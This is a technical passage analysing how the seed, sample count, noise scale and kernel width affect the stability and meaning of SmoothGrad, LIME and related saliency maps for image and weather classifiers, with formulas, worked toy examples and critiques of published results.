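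If a background pixel has a target of zero, its average gradient over *N* samples is still slightly above or below zero by chance, and taking the absolute value turns either error into a positive score. If the error follows a bell curve, the expected score is about 0.80√(*v*/*N*), where *v* is the variance of a single sample's gradient. A pixel with a strong target is hardly affected, because its average almost never changes sign.

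With *V*/*S*² = 50 and the noise spread evenly over the pixels, the background pixel scores about 0.80*S* at 50 samples and 0.20*S* at 800. A pixel with a target of 3*S* scores about 3*S* at both counts, so it is less than four times as bright as the background at 50 samples and 15 times as bright at 800. Comparing sample counts reveals this background haze, which comparing seeds would miss because every seed produces about the same amount of it.

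Software can also take the absolute value of each gradient before averaging. The average is then an unbiased estimate of a different target. For the background pixel, that target is about 0.80√*v* if the gradients follow a bell curve, so the haze stays however many samples the user takes. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, offers versions that combine the squares of the gradients or compute the variance of the gradients. The average of the squares estimates the squared signed target plus *v*, so a pixel can score highly just because its gradient fluctuates. MONAI has an option for magnitudes, which is on by default. Two maps labelled "SmoothGrad" may therefore differ because of how the software combines the gradients, even with the same seed, sample count and noise scale.

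### How many samples guarantee a given accuracy

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, derive a number of samples that is enough for any classifier whose gradient is bounded. Let *G* be the bound on the gradient, *d* the number of inputs, *ε* the largest error that the user accepts and *δ* the accepted chance of exceeding it. Their Proposition 1 states that if

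*N* ≥ *C*(*G*/*ε*)² ln(*d*/*δ*)

for some constant *C*, then the distance between the SmoothGrad map and its target is at most *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all inputs.

Halving *ε* quadruples the required number of samples, consistent with the 1/√*N* rule. The number of inputs matters much less because it enters the bound only through a logarithm. A colour image with 150,528 values has about 10,000 times as many inputs as a table with 15 features, but at *δ* = 0.05 its bound is only 2.6 times as high.

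The published proof has a gap, although the result holds if *G* bounds the length of the gradient. The proof requires each input's error to stay below *ε*/√*d*, which the stated number of samples does not ensure when a few inputs account for most of the variation. A more direct argument avoids this problem. Each gradient has length at most *G*, so with *N* samples the average squared distance between the map and its target is at most *G*²/*N*, whatever the number of inputs. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of independent samples, then limits the chance of a much larger distance. About 12(*G*/*ε*)² samples are therefore enough for 95 per cent confidence, or about 1,200 for an error of a tenth of *G*.

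Both versions are worst-case guarantees. *G* must be at least as large as the steepest gradient the classifier has anywhere, and its value is normally unknown for a large image network. An error of a tenth of *G* may also be large compared with the map. The target is far shorter than a typical single gradient if the gradients of the noisy copies mostly cancel, as they do when *V* is much larger than *S*².

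In practice, Agarwal and colleagues needed far fewer samples than their derivation required. They trained small networks, with ten units in each hidden layer, on three datasets: simulated points (2 features), Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy (15) and online shopping sessions (11). They tested convergence by comparing SmoothGrad with a variant of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the inputs. The same paper shows that the two methods have the same target, so their explanations should grow closer as the sample count rises. On all three datasets, the two methods agreed closely at about 100 samples. Explanations converged more slowly for a bankruptcy model that was trained less thoroughly and had 86 per cent accuracy instead of 96.

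The experiment shows that the guarantee can be very conservative, but the figure of 100 does not apply to photographs. The networks tested were tiny, with at most 15 inputs and a smooth activation function. The gradients of an image network with ReLU units can jump between two images that look identical, which makes *V* larger and slows convergence. Finding the number of samples needed for a photograph requires repeated runs on that kind of network.

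### What the SAM study measured

Bansal and colleagues kept σ at 0.15 when they compared the 50-sample maps with maps made from more samples. The average SSIM over the four comparisons and all images was 0.64 for the standard GoogLeNet and 0.79 for the standard ResNet-50. The robust versions scored close to 1.

SmoothGrad is "sensitive to sample sizes", as the paper's section title states, but the scores mainly reflect the sampling error of the 50-sample reference, which a user can reduce by drawing more samples. A score of 0.64 between two 800-sample runs would be much more worrying.

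The two averages are close to the 0.64 and 0.78 that the correlation formulas gave for fresh and repeated noise, but only by coincidence, because those were Pearson correlations for an invented ratio of *V* to *S*². Repeated noise would not explain the difference between the networks if the same program produced both sets of maps. GoogLeNet may score lower because its gradients are noisier relative to its target. But SSIM also rises when a few extreme pixels flatten the rest of the map during scaling, so ResNet-50's higher score does not prove that its maps converge faster.

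Bansal and colleagues report a spread of 0.32 alongside the average SSIM for GoogLeNet, compared with 0.024 for ResNet-50. The 0.32 could be a misprint for 0.032. For the accuracy scores, they computed the spread across sample counts for each image and then averaged over the images. If they did the same for SSIM, a spread of 0.32 would mean that the four comparisons typically gave very different results for the same image. That would be surprising, because the spreads of the accuracy scores are similar for the two networks.

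SSIM can also be lower on individual images than the averages suggest. Bansal and colleagues picked out the image on which the standard and robust ResNet-50 differed most, and the standard network's SSIM on that image was only 0.36. They showed its maps at every sample count, along with the 800-sample map minus the 50-sample map. They noted that the maps may look stable to a viewer even though individual pixels change.

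### Why the maps can still look finished at 50 samples

This observation helps to reconcile the SAM study with the remark by Smilkov and colleagues in 2017 that they saw little change in the pictures beyond 50 samples. They were judging by eye, on the Inception v3 network with 10 per cent noise. In the illustration with *V*/*S*² = 50, the typical error at a pixel is about 7*S* with one sample, *S* with 50 and 0.25*S* with 800. The first 49 additional samples remove about eight times as much error as the next 750. Someone watching the map develop therefore sees most of the improvement early, but the remaining error still affects a similarity measure.

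A viewer also tends to take in patches of an image rather than single pixels. If the target is constant within blocks of 7 × 7 pixels and the pixel errors are independent, averaging over a block divides the error variance by 49 and leaves the target unchanged. Two 50-sample maps that correlate at 0.50 pixel by pixel would then correlate at 0.98 block by block. The correlation rises less in real maps, because the errors of neighbouring pixels are partly correlated and the target varies within a block. Two maps can still highlight nearly the same part of the photograph while differing at most of the individual pixels inside it.

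The noise may also have been weaker in the 2017 experiments. If *V*/*S*² had been as high as 50, the background haze in an absolute-value map would have fallen by three quarters between 50 and 800 samples, and Smilkov and colleagues would probably have noticed. The ratio for their network and noise level was perhaps well below 50. A reader could calculate it from two runs that differ only in the seed, but neither paper reports such a pair.

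Fifty samples may well be enough to tell whether a network relies on the dog or the sofa. Ranking pixels, outlining a small lesion or subtracting one map from another takes more, and anyone doing so should use a second seed to check that the number is sufficient.

Taking more samples does not remove noise that comes from the network's training. Woerl (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, reports that the image gradients of convolutional networks can contain significant noise from the random starting weights and the random choice of training batches. This noise is the same in every SmoothGrad run on a given trained network, so any part that survives the averaging remains in the map SmoothGrad converges to as the sample count grows. The maps from two seeds can be almost identical at 5,000 samples and still show a pattern that would change if the network were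 retrained.

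## SmoothGrad under different noise scales

Unlike the seed and the sample count, the noise scale σ changes the expected gradient that SmoothGrad estimates, so more samples cannot remove its effect on the saliency map.

### The gradient of a blurred classifier

Define the blurred classifier *f*_σ by

*f*_σ(*x*) = E[*f*(*x* + *ε*)],

where E is the average over all noise patterns *ε* with standard deviation σ. If the image changes slightly, every noisy copy changes by the same amount, so the change in the average output is the average of the changes. In symbols,

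∇*f*_σ(*x*) = E[∇*f*(*x* + *ε*)].

Signed SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side. The left-hand side is the plain gradient of *f*_σ, the classifier blurred over a width of σ, so changing σ changes the function being explained.

In the toy model *f* = max(0, *x*₁) + 0.75*x*₂, blurring rounds off the bend in max(0, *x*₁) and leaves the slope of the straight part unchanged. At *x*₁ = 0.1 the targets are:

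| Noise scale σ | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 1.00 | 0.75 | *x*₁ |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.75 | *x*₁ |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | *x*₂ |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.75 | *x*₂ |

The ranking flips at σ ≈ 0.148, with no randomness involved. Both rankings are correct because *x*₁ has the steeper effect close to the input, but in a wider neighbourhood *x*₁ is often below zero, where it has no effect.

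### Which responses survive the blur

A classifier's output can also rise and fall repeatedly as a pixel value changes. For example, *f* = sin(2*x*₁) + sin(10*x*₂) oscillates slowly with *x*₁ and quickly with *x*₂. At (0, 0), the slope of each term sin(*ωx*) is *ω*, and blurring multiplies it by exp(−σ²*ω*²/2), which is much smaller for the faster wave.

| Noise scale σ | Target for the slow wave | Target for the fast wave | Typical error for the fast wave at 50 samples |
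|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 10.00 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.96 | 6.07 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 1.85 | 1.35 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The plain gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency, which exaggerates fast waves, while the noise suppresses them. Together, these two effects favour waves with *ω* near 1/σ. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, call this combination a band-pass filter, and *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) also uses this description. The frequencies here describe how the output responds to a changing pixel value, not fine detail in the photograph.

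### Absolute and squared gradients

SmoothGrad gives the gradient of the blurred function only if the software averages signed gradients. For *f* = |*x*| at *x* = 0.1, the slope of the blurred function is 0.68 at σ = 0.1, 0.38 at σ = 0.2 and 0.26 at σ = 0.3. The average absolute gradient is 1 at all three noise scales. The absolute version would therefore look perfectly stable in a test of noise scales, but only because it ignores the sign of each gradient. Taking the absolute value after averaging avoids this problem because it gives the size of the blurred function's gradient.

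Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer to average squared gradients because, with symmetric noise, slopes of opposite sign on the two sides of the input cancel. For |*x*| at *x* = 0, the signed target is zero at every σ even though the output depends on *x*, while the squared version gives 1. This is a fair objection to signed averages, but they also apply the band-pass filter to squared gradients, and their formula fails even for a single wave. For sin(10*x*), the average squared slope approaches 50 as σ grows, while the formula predicts that it falls to zero.

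### The same target without gradients

The dependence on σ is not peculiar to gradient methods. C-LIME, the variant of LIME that Agarwal and colleagues compared with SmoothGrad, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for the noisy copies by ordinary least squares, with every copy weighted equally. Theorem 1 in their paper gives the target that the two methods share, in which input *i* has the score

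cov(*a*ᵢ, *f*(*a*)) / σ²,

where *a* is a noisy copy. This measures how strongly the output varies together with that input, relative to how much the input itself varies.

The proof derives the formula separately for each method. For C-LIME, the formula follows because the slope of a least-squares fit to independent inputs is the covariance divided by the variance. For SmoothGrad, the proof uses Stein's lemma, which states that the covariance under Gaussian noise equals σ² times the average gradient. In the toy model, the least-squares line for max(0, *x*₁) therefore has a slope of 0.84 when σ is 0.1 and 0.69 when σ is 0.2.

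Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but it requires the function to have no jumps. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and SmoothGrad returns zero, while a line fitted to that output still has a slope. ReLU networks have no such jumps. The theorem also does not cover ordinary LIME on photographs, which greys out superpixels instead of adding Gaussian noise.

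### Steadier maps of a wider neighbourhood

Theorem 2 limits how fast the target can change with the input to a rate proportional to *G*/σ, where *G* is the bound on the classifier's gradient. As σ increases, the distributions of noisy copies of two similar images overlap more, so their average gradients can differ less. In the toy model, moving *x*₁ from 0.05 to −0.05 changes the plain gradient from 1 to 0. The SmoothGrad target falls from 0.69 to 0.31 at σ = 0.1 and only from 0.57 to 0.43 at σ = 0.3.

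More noise makes the map less sensitive to changes in the image, but the map then describes a wider neighbourhood around that image. In a colour image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, noise with σ = 0.1 moves nearly every copy a distance of about 39 from the original, and σ = 0.2 doubles that. By comparison, the adversarial training in the SAM study searched within a distance of 3. The maps can also look steadier because their values shrink. If the output is a probability, Theorem 1 implies that the map has a length of at most 1/(2σ), so the maps should be rescaled before they are compared across noise scales.

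The noise also produces pixel values that no real image contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that, with noise at 20 per cent of the range, nearly every SmoothGrad map uses such values, and that they make up as much as 12.6 per cent of the samples. Pixels near black or white are the most affected. Half the noisy copies of a completely black pixel fall below the valid range, while only about 1 per cent of the copies of a mid-grey pixel fall outside it.

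The number of samples that C-LIME needs also depends on σ. For a classifier with outputs between −1 and 1, Theorem 3 guarantees an error of at most *ε* with probability 1 − *δ* if

*n* ≥ *C* *d* ln(*d*/*δ*) / *m*²,

where *C* is a constant, *d* is the number of inputs and *m* is the smallest of *ε*σ², *ε*σ³/‖*x*‖, ‖*x*‖ and 1/σ². Here *ε* is the accepted error, not a noise pattern, and ‖*x*‖ is the length of the input vector. The required number rises steeply when σ is either very small or very large. It also grows in proportion to *d*, apart from the logarithm, whereas the guarantee for SmoothGrad depends on *d* only through a logarithm.

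In experiments on the bankruptcy data, Agarwal and colleagues tried σ² = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with each input scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The two methods agreed after fewer samples at each smaller σ². The researchers suspect that the mismatch at small σ arises because their analysis is worst-case. This is plausible, because a smooth network is almost linear over a short distance, so a few samples are enough to find its slope.

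They also compared each case's explanation with those of ten slightly altered versions. Again, a smaller σ² gave steady explanations with fewer samples, although Theorem 2 allows the target to change faster when σ² is small. These results are compatible because the theorem concerns the targets, while the measured differences also include sampling error. For a smooth network, a smaller σ² reduces that error, but this may not hold for an image network with ReLU units.

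### The usual 10 to 20 per cent

Theory does not provide a value for σ. Smilkov and colleagues arrived by eye at their recommendation of 10 to 20 per cent of the input range, and illustrated it on five photographs of gazelles with 50 samples each. The choice between these limits can matter. If the toy model's inputs run from 0 to 1, its ranking flips between σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2.

Researchers still follow this advice. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which maps how the pixels of a training image influence a prediction on another image, uses about 50 samples and sets σ between 5 and 20 per cent of the range. It bases these choices on its own trials and the 2017 recommendation. It helps to check the units of σ before copying a value, because preprocessing for ImageNet networks usually stretches the pixel range to more than 4. Noise with σ = 0.2 added after that step is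 less than 5 per cent of the range.

Bansal and colleagues varied σ between 0.1 and 0.3 (presumably as fractions of the pixel range, because their code follows the original) and found large changes for the standard classifiers. They plot the average scores without listing them, but state that the Spearman correlation for the robust GoogLeNet was 2.5 times that of the standard one. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the average for the standard GoogLeNet was at most 0.4.

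In the example they show, the standard ResNet-50's maps became noisier as σ increased. This seems to conflict with the blurred-classifier reading and with Mehrpanah and colleagues, who say that maps generally become smoother. Sampling error can explain the added noise. In the wave example, the error at 50 samples is about a tenth of the fast wave's target at σ = 0.1 but nine times the target at σ = 0.3. The blurred classifier is smoother at the larger noise scale, but 50 samples are too few to show that smoothness, and rescaling the map makes the remaining noise more visible.

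A tester can separate the two effects by running each noise scale with two seeds. Let *r*₁₁ and *r*₂₂ be the correlations between seeds at each noise scale, and *r*₁₂ the correlation between maps at different noise scales. For signed maps made with fresh noise, the correlation between the two targets is approximately

*r*₁₂ / √(*r*₁₁*r*₂₂).

If SmoothGrad maps at two noise scales correlate at 0.40, and maps from different seeds at the same scale correlate at 0.50 for both scales, then the maps they would converge to with more samples correlate at about 0.80. Most of the apparent effect of σ would then be sampling error.

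### Should σ leave the map unchanged?

Users have good reason to accept the premise of Bansal and colleagues that σ ideally should not change the map. A doctor who asks why a network flagged an X-ray wants to know about that network rather than a blurred version of it, and probably does not know that someone chose σ by eye. If 10 and 20 per cent noise highlight different parts of the image, the usual advice gives no reason to prefer one map over the other. A researcher could also pick whichever map best fits the story they want to tell. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn about this temptation and say that looking at only one frequency band is potentially misleading.

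A saliency map should not always be expected to stay the same when the noise scale σ changes. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a linear classifier has the same SmoothGrad map at every σ. A quadratic function does too, because its slopes above and below the input average to the slope at the input. Image networks are neither linear nor quadratic, so a method that gave the same map at every σ would miss real differences between their narrow and wide neighbourhoods. Sarpong and Commey list the distribution of perturbations among the five choices that define an attribution method, so changing σ changes what the method is meant to measure.

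How much a change with σ matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. The claim that *x*₁ matters more at σ = 0.1 is consistent with a different result at σ = 0.2. The broader claim that *x*₁ matters more to this classifier specifies no neighbourhood, so it should hold at every noise scale the researcher considers reasonable, which it does not in the toy model.

### Choosing σ for each image

Mehrpanah and colleagues want to replace the user's choice of noise scale, σ, with a rule. They multiply the total squared gradient at each σ by σ^(5/2) and choose the σ that gives the largest result. In their theory, the filter best matches the frequencies in the classifier's response at this σ. They apply the rule to whole datasets, single images and single pixels.

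A fixed rule makes results easier to reproduce, but the theory behind this one relies on the faulty formula for squared gradients. For a single wave, the product keeps rising with σ, so the rule never yields a value. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments in which the researchers removed pixels in the order of their rank in the map. They report that the rule can improve results. Choosing σ separately for each pixel also makes scores within a map less comparable, because they may describe different neighbourhoods.

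Their other proposal, SpectralLens, combines maps from several noise scales. If the software averages signed maps, the result is still the gradient of a classifier blurred with a mixture of noise scales instead of one. This avoids relying on a single σ, but someone still has to choose the range and the weights. Combining the maps can also hide a disagreement that separate maps at 5, 10 and 20 per cent would reveal.

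AdaptGrad changes the sampling to reduce the noise from out-of-range values. The link between SmoothGrad and C-LIME still holds when different pixels get different amounts of noise, because Theorem 1 applies to any invertible covariance matrix. However, the map then describes a different neighbourhood.

### When noise moves the highlights

Averaging can also spread out a highlight that is sharp in every individual map. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) studied this in a neural weather model in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*. They mapped how strongly predicted rain around Paris depended on high-altitude wind across France, using a grid with points about 2.5 km apart.

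One study added noise to the wind field and tracked the centre of each gradient map. Below a noise level of 0.4, the forecast error grew by less than 1 per cent, but the centres moved by 10 to 15 km on average, or about four to six grid points. When the model predicted five hours ahead using its own forecasts as input, the shift reached about 115 km. Gradients tended to weaken in one place and strengthen in a neighbouring one, which suggests that the highlighted areas moved and did not just vary randomly in strength.

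One likely cause is max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The gradient passes only through the location of that value, so noise that changes which value is largest also moves the gradient. Suppose a highlight falls on one of five neighbouring grid points with equal probability. The average map gives each point a fifth of the weight, and more samples will not sharpen it. Essafouri and colleagues treat this spreading as a failure of averaging, but the spread-out map is correct if the aim is to explain the blurred model.

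WassersteinGrad, an alternative to ordinary averaging, takes the absolute values of each saliency map and scales them to total 1. It then looks for the map that requires the least movement of weight to reach all the others, with each movement measured as the amount of weight times the squared distance it travels. If one map has a spot at position 1 and another has a spot at position 5, the ordinary average keeps two half-strength spots, while WassersteinGrad puts the weight around position 3, where neither map had any. This makes sense if both spots represent one displaced weather feature, but is misleading if they represent two separate features.

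The comparison used 100 heavy-rain events, with 20 noisy copies per map and noise at 20 per cent of the range. WassersteinGrad's maps were much steadier than SmoothGrad's when the input changed. For one-hour forecasts, their pattern changed about 21 times less. There is weaker evidence that they were more faithful to the model. For five-hour forecasts, they scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad's scored 0.757 on a test that removes highly ranked inputs, with standard errors of about 0.016. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 also use max pooling, so noise may move the highlights in saliency maps of photographs too, but Essafouri and colleagues tested only the weather model.

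## LIME under different seeds, sample counts and kernel widths

Like SmoothGrad, LIME explains a classifier's prediction by running the classifier on random variants of one image. Its kernel width is similar to SmoothGrad's noise scale because it controls how much variants far from the original image influence the explanation.

### From an image to a map

LIME has five steps for an image:

1. Divide the image into *d* superpixels.
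2. Draw *N* random masks. For each superpixel, a coin toss decides whether it stays (*z*ⱼ = 1) or disappears (*z*ⱼ = 0). The first mask is an exception and keeps the whole image.
3. Make a copy of the image for each mask, fill the missing superpixels (by default with their own average colour) and run the classifier on the copy.
4. Give each copy a weight *π* = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original and *σ* now stands for the kernel width.
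5. Find the intercept *b* and the scores *v*ⱼ that minimise

Σ *π*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *b* − Σ *v*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ)² + *α* Σ *v*ⱼ²,

where *f*ᵢ is the classifier's probability for copy *i*. The last term is the penalty on large scores, which makes the fit a ridge regression. The scores *v*ⱼ, painted onto their superpixels, form the map.

Step 2 is always random. Step 1 is sometimes random too, because quickshift, the default algorithm for drawing superpixels, breaks ties with random numbers. The remaining steps return the same map if the superpixels and masks are the same.

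The LIME package has two seeds, one for the whole explainer and one for the segmentation only. If the user sets only the segmentation seed, the superpixels stay fixed but the masks change on every run. Setting the explainer's seed fixes both, because the package then draws the segmentation seed from the same random generator. If neither seed is set, two maps may differ in their superpixel borders as well as their scores, so a region in one map may have no exact match in the other.

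### What the SAM study found

Bansal and colleagues avoided this complication by dividing each image into 50 superpixels with SLIC, a segmentation algorithm that uses no random numbers. The average SSIM between the map from seed 0 and the maps from four other seeds was 0.59 for the standard GoogLeNet and 0.56 for the standard ResNet-50. The reported spread was about 0.05 for both, so the four comparisons for an image probably gave similar results, and one unusual seed does not explain the low averages.

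They also compared maps from 500 and 1,000 masks and again found clear differences, though they showed the averages only in a plot, without exact values. As with SmoothGrad, if the 1,000-mask run included the same 500 masks, this comparison understates how much independent runs differ.

The study does not specify whether the maps in the seed test used 500 or 1,000 masks, a choice that considerably affects the sampling error.

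### How large the sampling error should be

When all copies have equal weight, a superpixel's score is roughly the average output of the copies that contain it minus the average output of the copies that lack it. Each average covers about *N*/2 copies. Let *s* be the typical distance between the classifier's output and the best linear fit. The variance of each average is then 2*s*²/*N*, and the standard error of the score is

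√(4*s*²/*N*) = 2*s*/√*N*.

The classifier is deterministic, so *s* measures how badly a linear model describes it. Suppose a network gives "match stick" a probability of 0.4 if both the head and the stick are visible, and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit gives each part a score of 0.2 and misses every copy by exactly 0.1. These misses balance out differently depending on which copies the run includes, and that produces the sampling error.

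With *s* = 0.1, the standard error is 0.0063 at 1,000 samples and 0.0016 at 16,384. The standard error of the difference between two scores is √2 times as large. The table shows how often LIME would put two regions in the wrong order if their targets differ by 0.01, for example 0.03 and 0.02.

| Samples | Where this count appears | Wrong order in one run | Two seeds disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | default in Xplique | 33% | 44% |
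| 500 | shorter run in the SAM study | 21% | 34% |
| 1,000 | default in the LIME package | 13% | 23% |
| 5,000 | default in DIANNA | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 16,384 | example in the GLIME paper | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The first row is somewhat optimistic for an image with 50 superpixels, because 150 samples are few for a fit with 51 unknowns. The defaults come from software documentation. Xplique implements its own version of LIME, and DIANNA's *lime_image* wraps the original package but raises the sample count fivefold. Two people who report "LIME with default settings" may therefore have very different sampling errors.

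The formula for the correlation between two SmoothGrad maps also applies to LIME, with 4*s*² as the variance of a single sample. If the target scores in an image have a standard deviation of 0.01, two maps from different seeds should correlate at about 0.56 with 500 samples, 0.71 with 1,000 and 0.98 with 16,384. So LIME can be quite unstable at the usual sample counts even if nothing is wrong with its weighting, but this instability should have nearly vanished at 16,384 samples.

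### The case for vanishing weights

Tan and colleagues found that LIME explanations can change with the random seed even when many samples are used. In their opening example, two seeds gave clearly different maps of the same image with 16,384 samples, and the Jaccard overlap between the lists of top regions was below 0.4. They also tested one image from each of 100 ImageNet classes on two networks, ResNet18 and a small Swin transformer, with ten seeds per image and the superpixels fixed. At a kernel width of 0.25, the average overlap of the top 20 regions was only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples.

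For an image with 40 superpixels, two random lists of 20 would share about ten regions, an overlap of 0.33. An overlap of 0.4 means about eleven shared regions, so LIME's ranking in this experiment was barely more repeatable than a random one, at least for images with about 40 superpixels.

Tan and colleagues blame the weights in step 4. Their distance *D* is the Euclidean distance between the mask and a row of ones, which equals the square root of the number of missing superpixels. At a width of 0.25, a copy missing one superpixel has a weight of e⁻¹⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, and a copy missing 10 of 20 has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The coin tosses almost never produce a copy missing only one superpixel, so nearly all the copies in a run have negligible weight. The penalty then outweighs the data and pushes every score close to zero.

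The ranking that remains comes from very few copies. Among 16,384 random masks of 40 superpixels, the fullest one (apart from the original) typically lacks about eight, and a copy missing one more has a ten-millionth of its weight. If the probability falls in the fullest copy, LIME gives its highest scores to the superpixels that this copy lacks. Another seed produces a different fullest copy and so a different ranking.

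Tan and colleagues removed the weights and the penalty in turn to separate their effects. LIME became much more stable at narrow widths without the weights, but only slightly more stable without the penalty. This supports the part of their explanation about the weights more than the part about the penalty. A strong penalty makes the scores tiny, but shrinking them all by a similar factor does not change their order, whereas losing nearly all the samples does.

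### The distance that the software uses

Tan and colleagues describe their setting as LIME's default, but only the kernel width of 0.25 is the package's default. They write in their appendix that they used Euclidean distance, citing a recommendation for images in the original LIME paper. According to the LIME package's documentation, its image explainer uses cosine distance by default. The mix-up is understandable, since the same documentation describes the kernel as a function of "euclidean distances".

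The cosine distance between a mask and a row of ones is 1 − √(*k*/*d*), where *k* of the *d* superpixels remain. A half-masked copy of the image is therefore at a distance of about 0.29, regardless of the number of superpixels. At a kernel width of 0.25, its weight is exp(−0.29²/0.25²), or about 0.25. The LIME package also takes the square root of the exponential, which raises the weight to about 0.50.

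The weights vary little at the default settings. With 50 superpixels, most masks keep 18 to 32, and the package's formula gives these copies weights from about 0.28 to 0.73. By a standard measure, (Σ*π*)²/Σ*π*², where *π* is a copy's weight, 1,000 samples carry as much information as about 950 equally weighted ones. At its default strength of 1, the penalty shrinks the scores by less than 1 per cent.

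Vanishing weights therefore explain the results of Tan and colleagues, but not the instability of LIME at its default settings. Bansal and colleagues report using the package's defaults for everything except the seed, sample count and superpixels, so their maps presumably came from copies with nearly equal weights. The differences they found between seeds should be ordinary sampling error, which would shrink with more samples.

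A kernel that is too narrow for the distance can still ruin an explanation. Xplique uses Euclidean distance with a width of 45, and its documentation warns that the width must suit the size of the inputs. Otherwise every weight may be close to zero, which gives poor results or undefined values. Users can check for this before running the classifier by computing (Σ*π*)²/Σ*π*², which requires only the masks and the weights.

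The choice of distance also affects how to read a small user study in the GLIME paper. Ten participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well the explanations of correct predictions matched their own intuition. LIME averaged 2.96 and GLIME 3.37. In another test, they rated how much the explanations helped them understand wrong predictions, and the averages were 2.33 and 3.42. If the LIME maps came from the same Euclidean setting, the participants were comparing GLIME with a nearly random ranking rather than with LIME as most people run it.

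### Copies with nothing missing

Tan and colleagues propose GLIME as a fix. GLIME-Binomial draws masks in proportion to their weights and counts each one equally, whereas LIME draws them evenly and then weights them. With the Euclidean distance, a mask's weight is a product of one factor per superpixel, so GLIME-Binomial can keep each superpixel independently with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/*σ*²)). With unlimited samples and a correctly scaled penalty, the result is the same as LIME's.

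The table gives this probability at four widths, and the overlap of the top 20 regions that Tan and colleagues measured for GLIME-Binomial.

| Kernel width | Chance of keeping a superpixel | Superpixels missing per copy, out of 40 | Overlap at 128 samples | Overlap at 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000045 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 10.8 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
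| 5 | 0.51 | 19.6 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The best result, at a width of 0.25, looks suspicious. Under the published formula, a given superpixel is missing from about one in nine million copies. A run of 1,024 copies of an image with 40 superpixels would have about a 1 in 200 chance of containing even one missing superpixel. In all other runs, the classifier would receive the unaltered image 1,024 times, so every superpixel would get the same score and the top 20 would depend on how the software orders ties. Software usually orders ties the same way each time, so the overlap between seeds would be nearly perfect even though the map would contain no information about the network.

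This would explain the high overlap but not how it changes with the sample count. If almost every run were empty, the overlap would already be nearly 1 at 128 samples and would fall slightly as the first missing superpixels appeared, but Tan and colleagues report a rise from 0.952 to 0.998. Their program may therefore have drawn masks with a different probability from the one in the paper. Counting the missing superpixels in its samples would be a sensible check before relying on the result.

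Their theory does not support fast convergence at this width either. It guarantees an accurate GLIME-Binomial map if the number of samples is at least proportional to

*d*⁵ exp(4/*σ*²) ln(4*d*/*δ*)/*ε*²,

where *ε* is the accepted error and *δ* the accepted chance of exceeding it. At a width of 0.25, the exponential alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. The corresponding guarantee for LIME is far worse, with a factor of 2⁸ᵈ and twice the exponent in the exponential. Tan and colleagues conclude that GLIME converges exponentially faster. Both formulas give numbers of samples that suffice, though, and a larger sufficient number does not prove that LIME needs that many. The stronger evidence is that GLIME was more stable than LIME at the same width and sample count, including at widths where its copies do lack superpixels.

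The bottom row of the table is more useful for judging ordinary LIME. At a Euclidean width of 5, GLIME-Binomial keeps an average of 51 per cent of the superpixels. LIME's default cosine weighting keeps an average of about 52 per cent when there are 50 superpixels, so the two methods explain nearly the same neighbourhood. At 1,024 samples the overlap was 0.66, so two lists of 20 regions share about 16. That is well above chance, but a user who reruns LIME can expect several of the top 20 regions to change.

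GLIME also includes variants that add noise to the image instead of removing superpixels. The Gaussian version had an overlap between 0.87 and 0.91 at all four widths. However, it measures how the classifier responds to noise, which is different from what LIME measures, and its greater stability does not make LIME's scores more accurate.

### How the kernel width changes the target

The kernel width also affects what LIME estimates. Suppose a classifier's probability is

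*f* = 0.6*z*₁*z*₂ + 0.4*z*₃.

Regions 1 and 2 together add 0.6 to the probability, but only if both are visible, while region 3 adds 0.4 on its own. Removing region 1 lowers the probability by 0.6 only in copies that contain region 2, so region 1's target is 0.6 times the weighted share of those copies. Region 3's target is always 0.4.

At a Euclidean width of 5, that share is 0.51 and region 1 has a target of 0.31, below region 3. At a width of 1, the share is 0.73 and the target is 0.44, so region 1 ranks above region 3. Both rankings are correct, but the one from the narrower kernel applies to small departures from the original image, where region 2 is usually still present, and the one from the wider kernel applies to copies with about half the image missing.

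In ordinary LIME with 40 superpixels and a Euclidean kernel width of 1, the effective sample size is only about 1/2,300 of the number of samples drawn. At a width of 5, it is almost the full number. GLIME-Binomial avoids the loss at narrow widths because it draws the relevant masks directly.

Under cosine distance, widening the kernel beyond the default of 0.25 changes the target very little, because the default already gives nearly equal weights. DIANNA sets the width to 25, a hundred times the default of the package it wraps, but in the example this would only move region 1 from about 0.31 to 0.30. Reducing the width to 0.1 has a larger effect. With 50 superpixels, the weighted copies then keep about 58 per cent of the superpixels on average, and 1,000 samples carry about as much information as 350 equally weighted ones.

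At the default settings for images, LIME's sample weights hardly make the explanation local, although Ribeiro and colleagues introduced them for that purpose. The scores mostly describe how the classifier responds when a random half of the picture is missing. To learn about smaller changes, a user needs a narrower kernel and more samples, or masks that remove fewer superpixels.

### Repairs and what they cost

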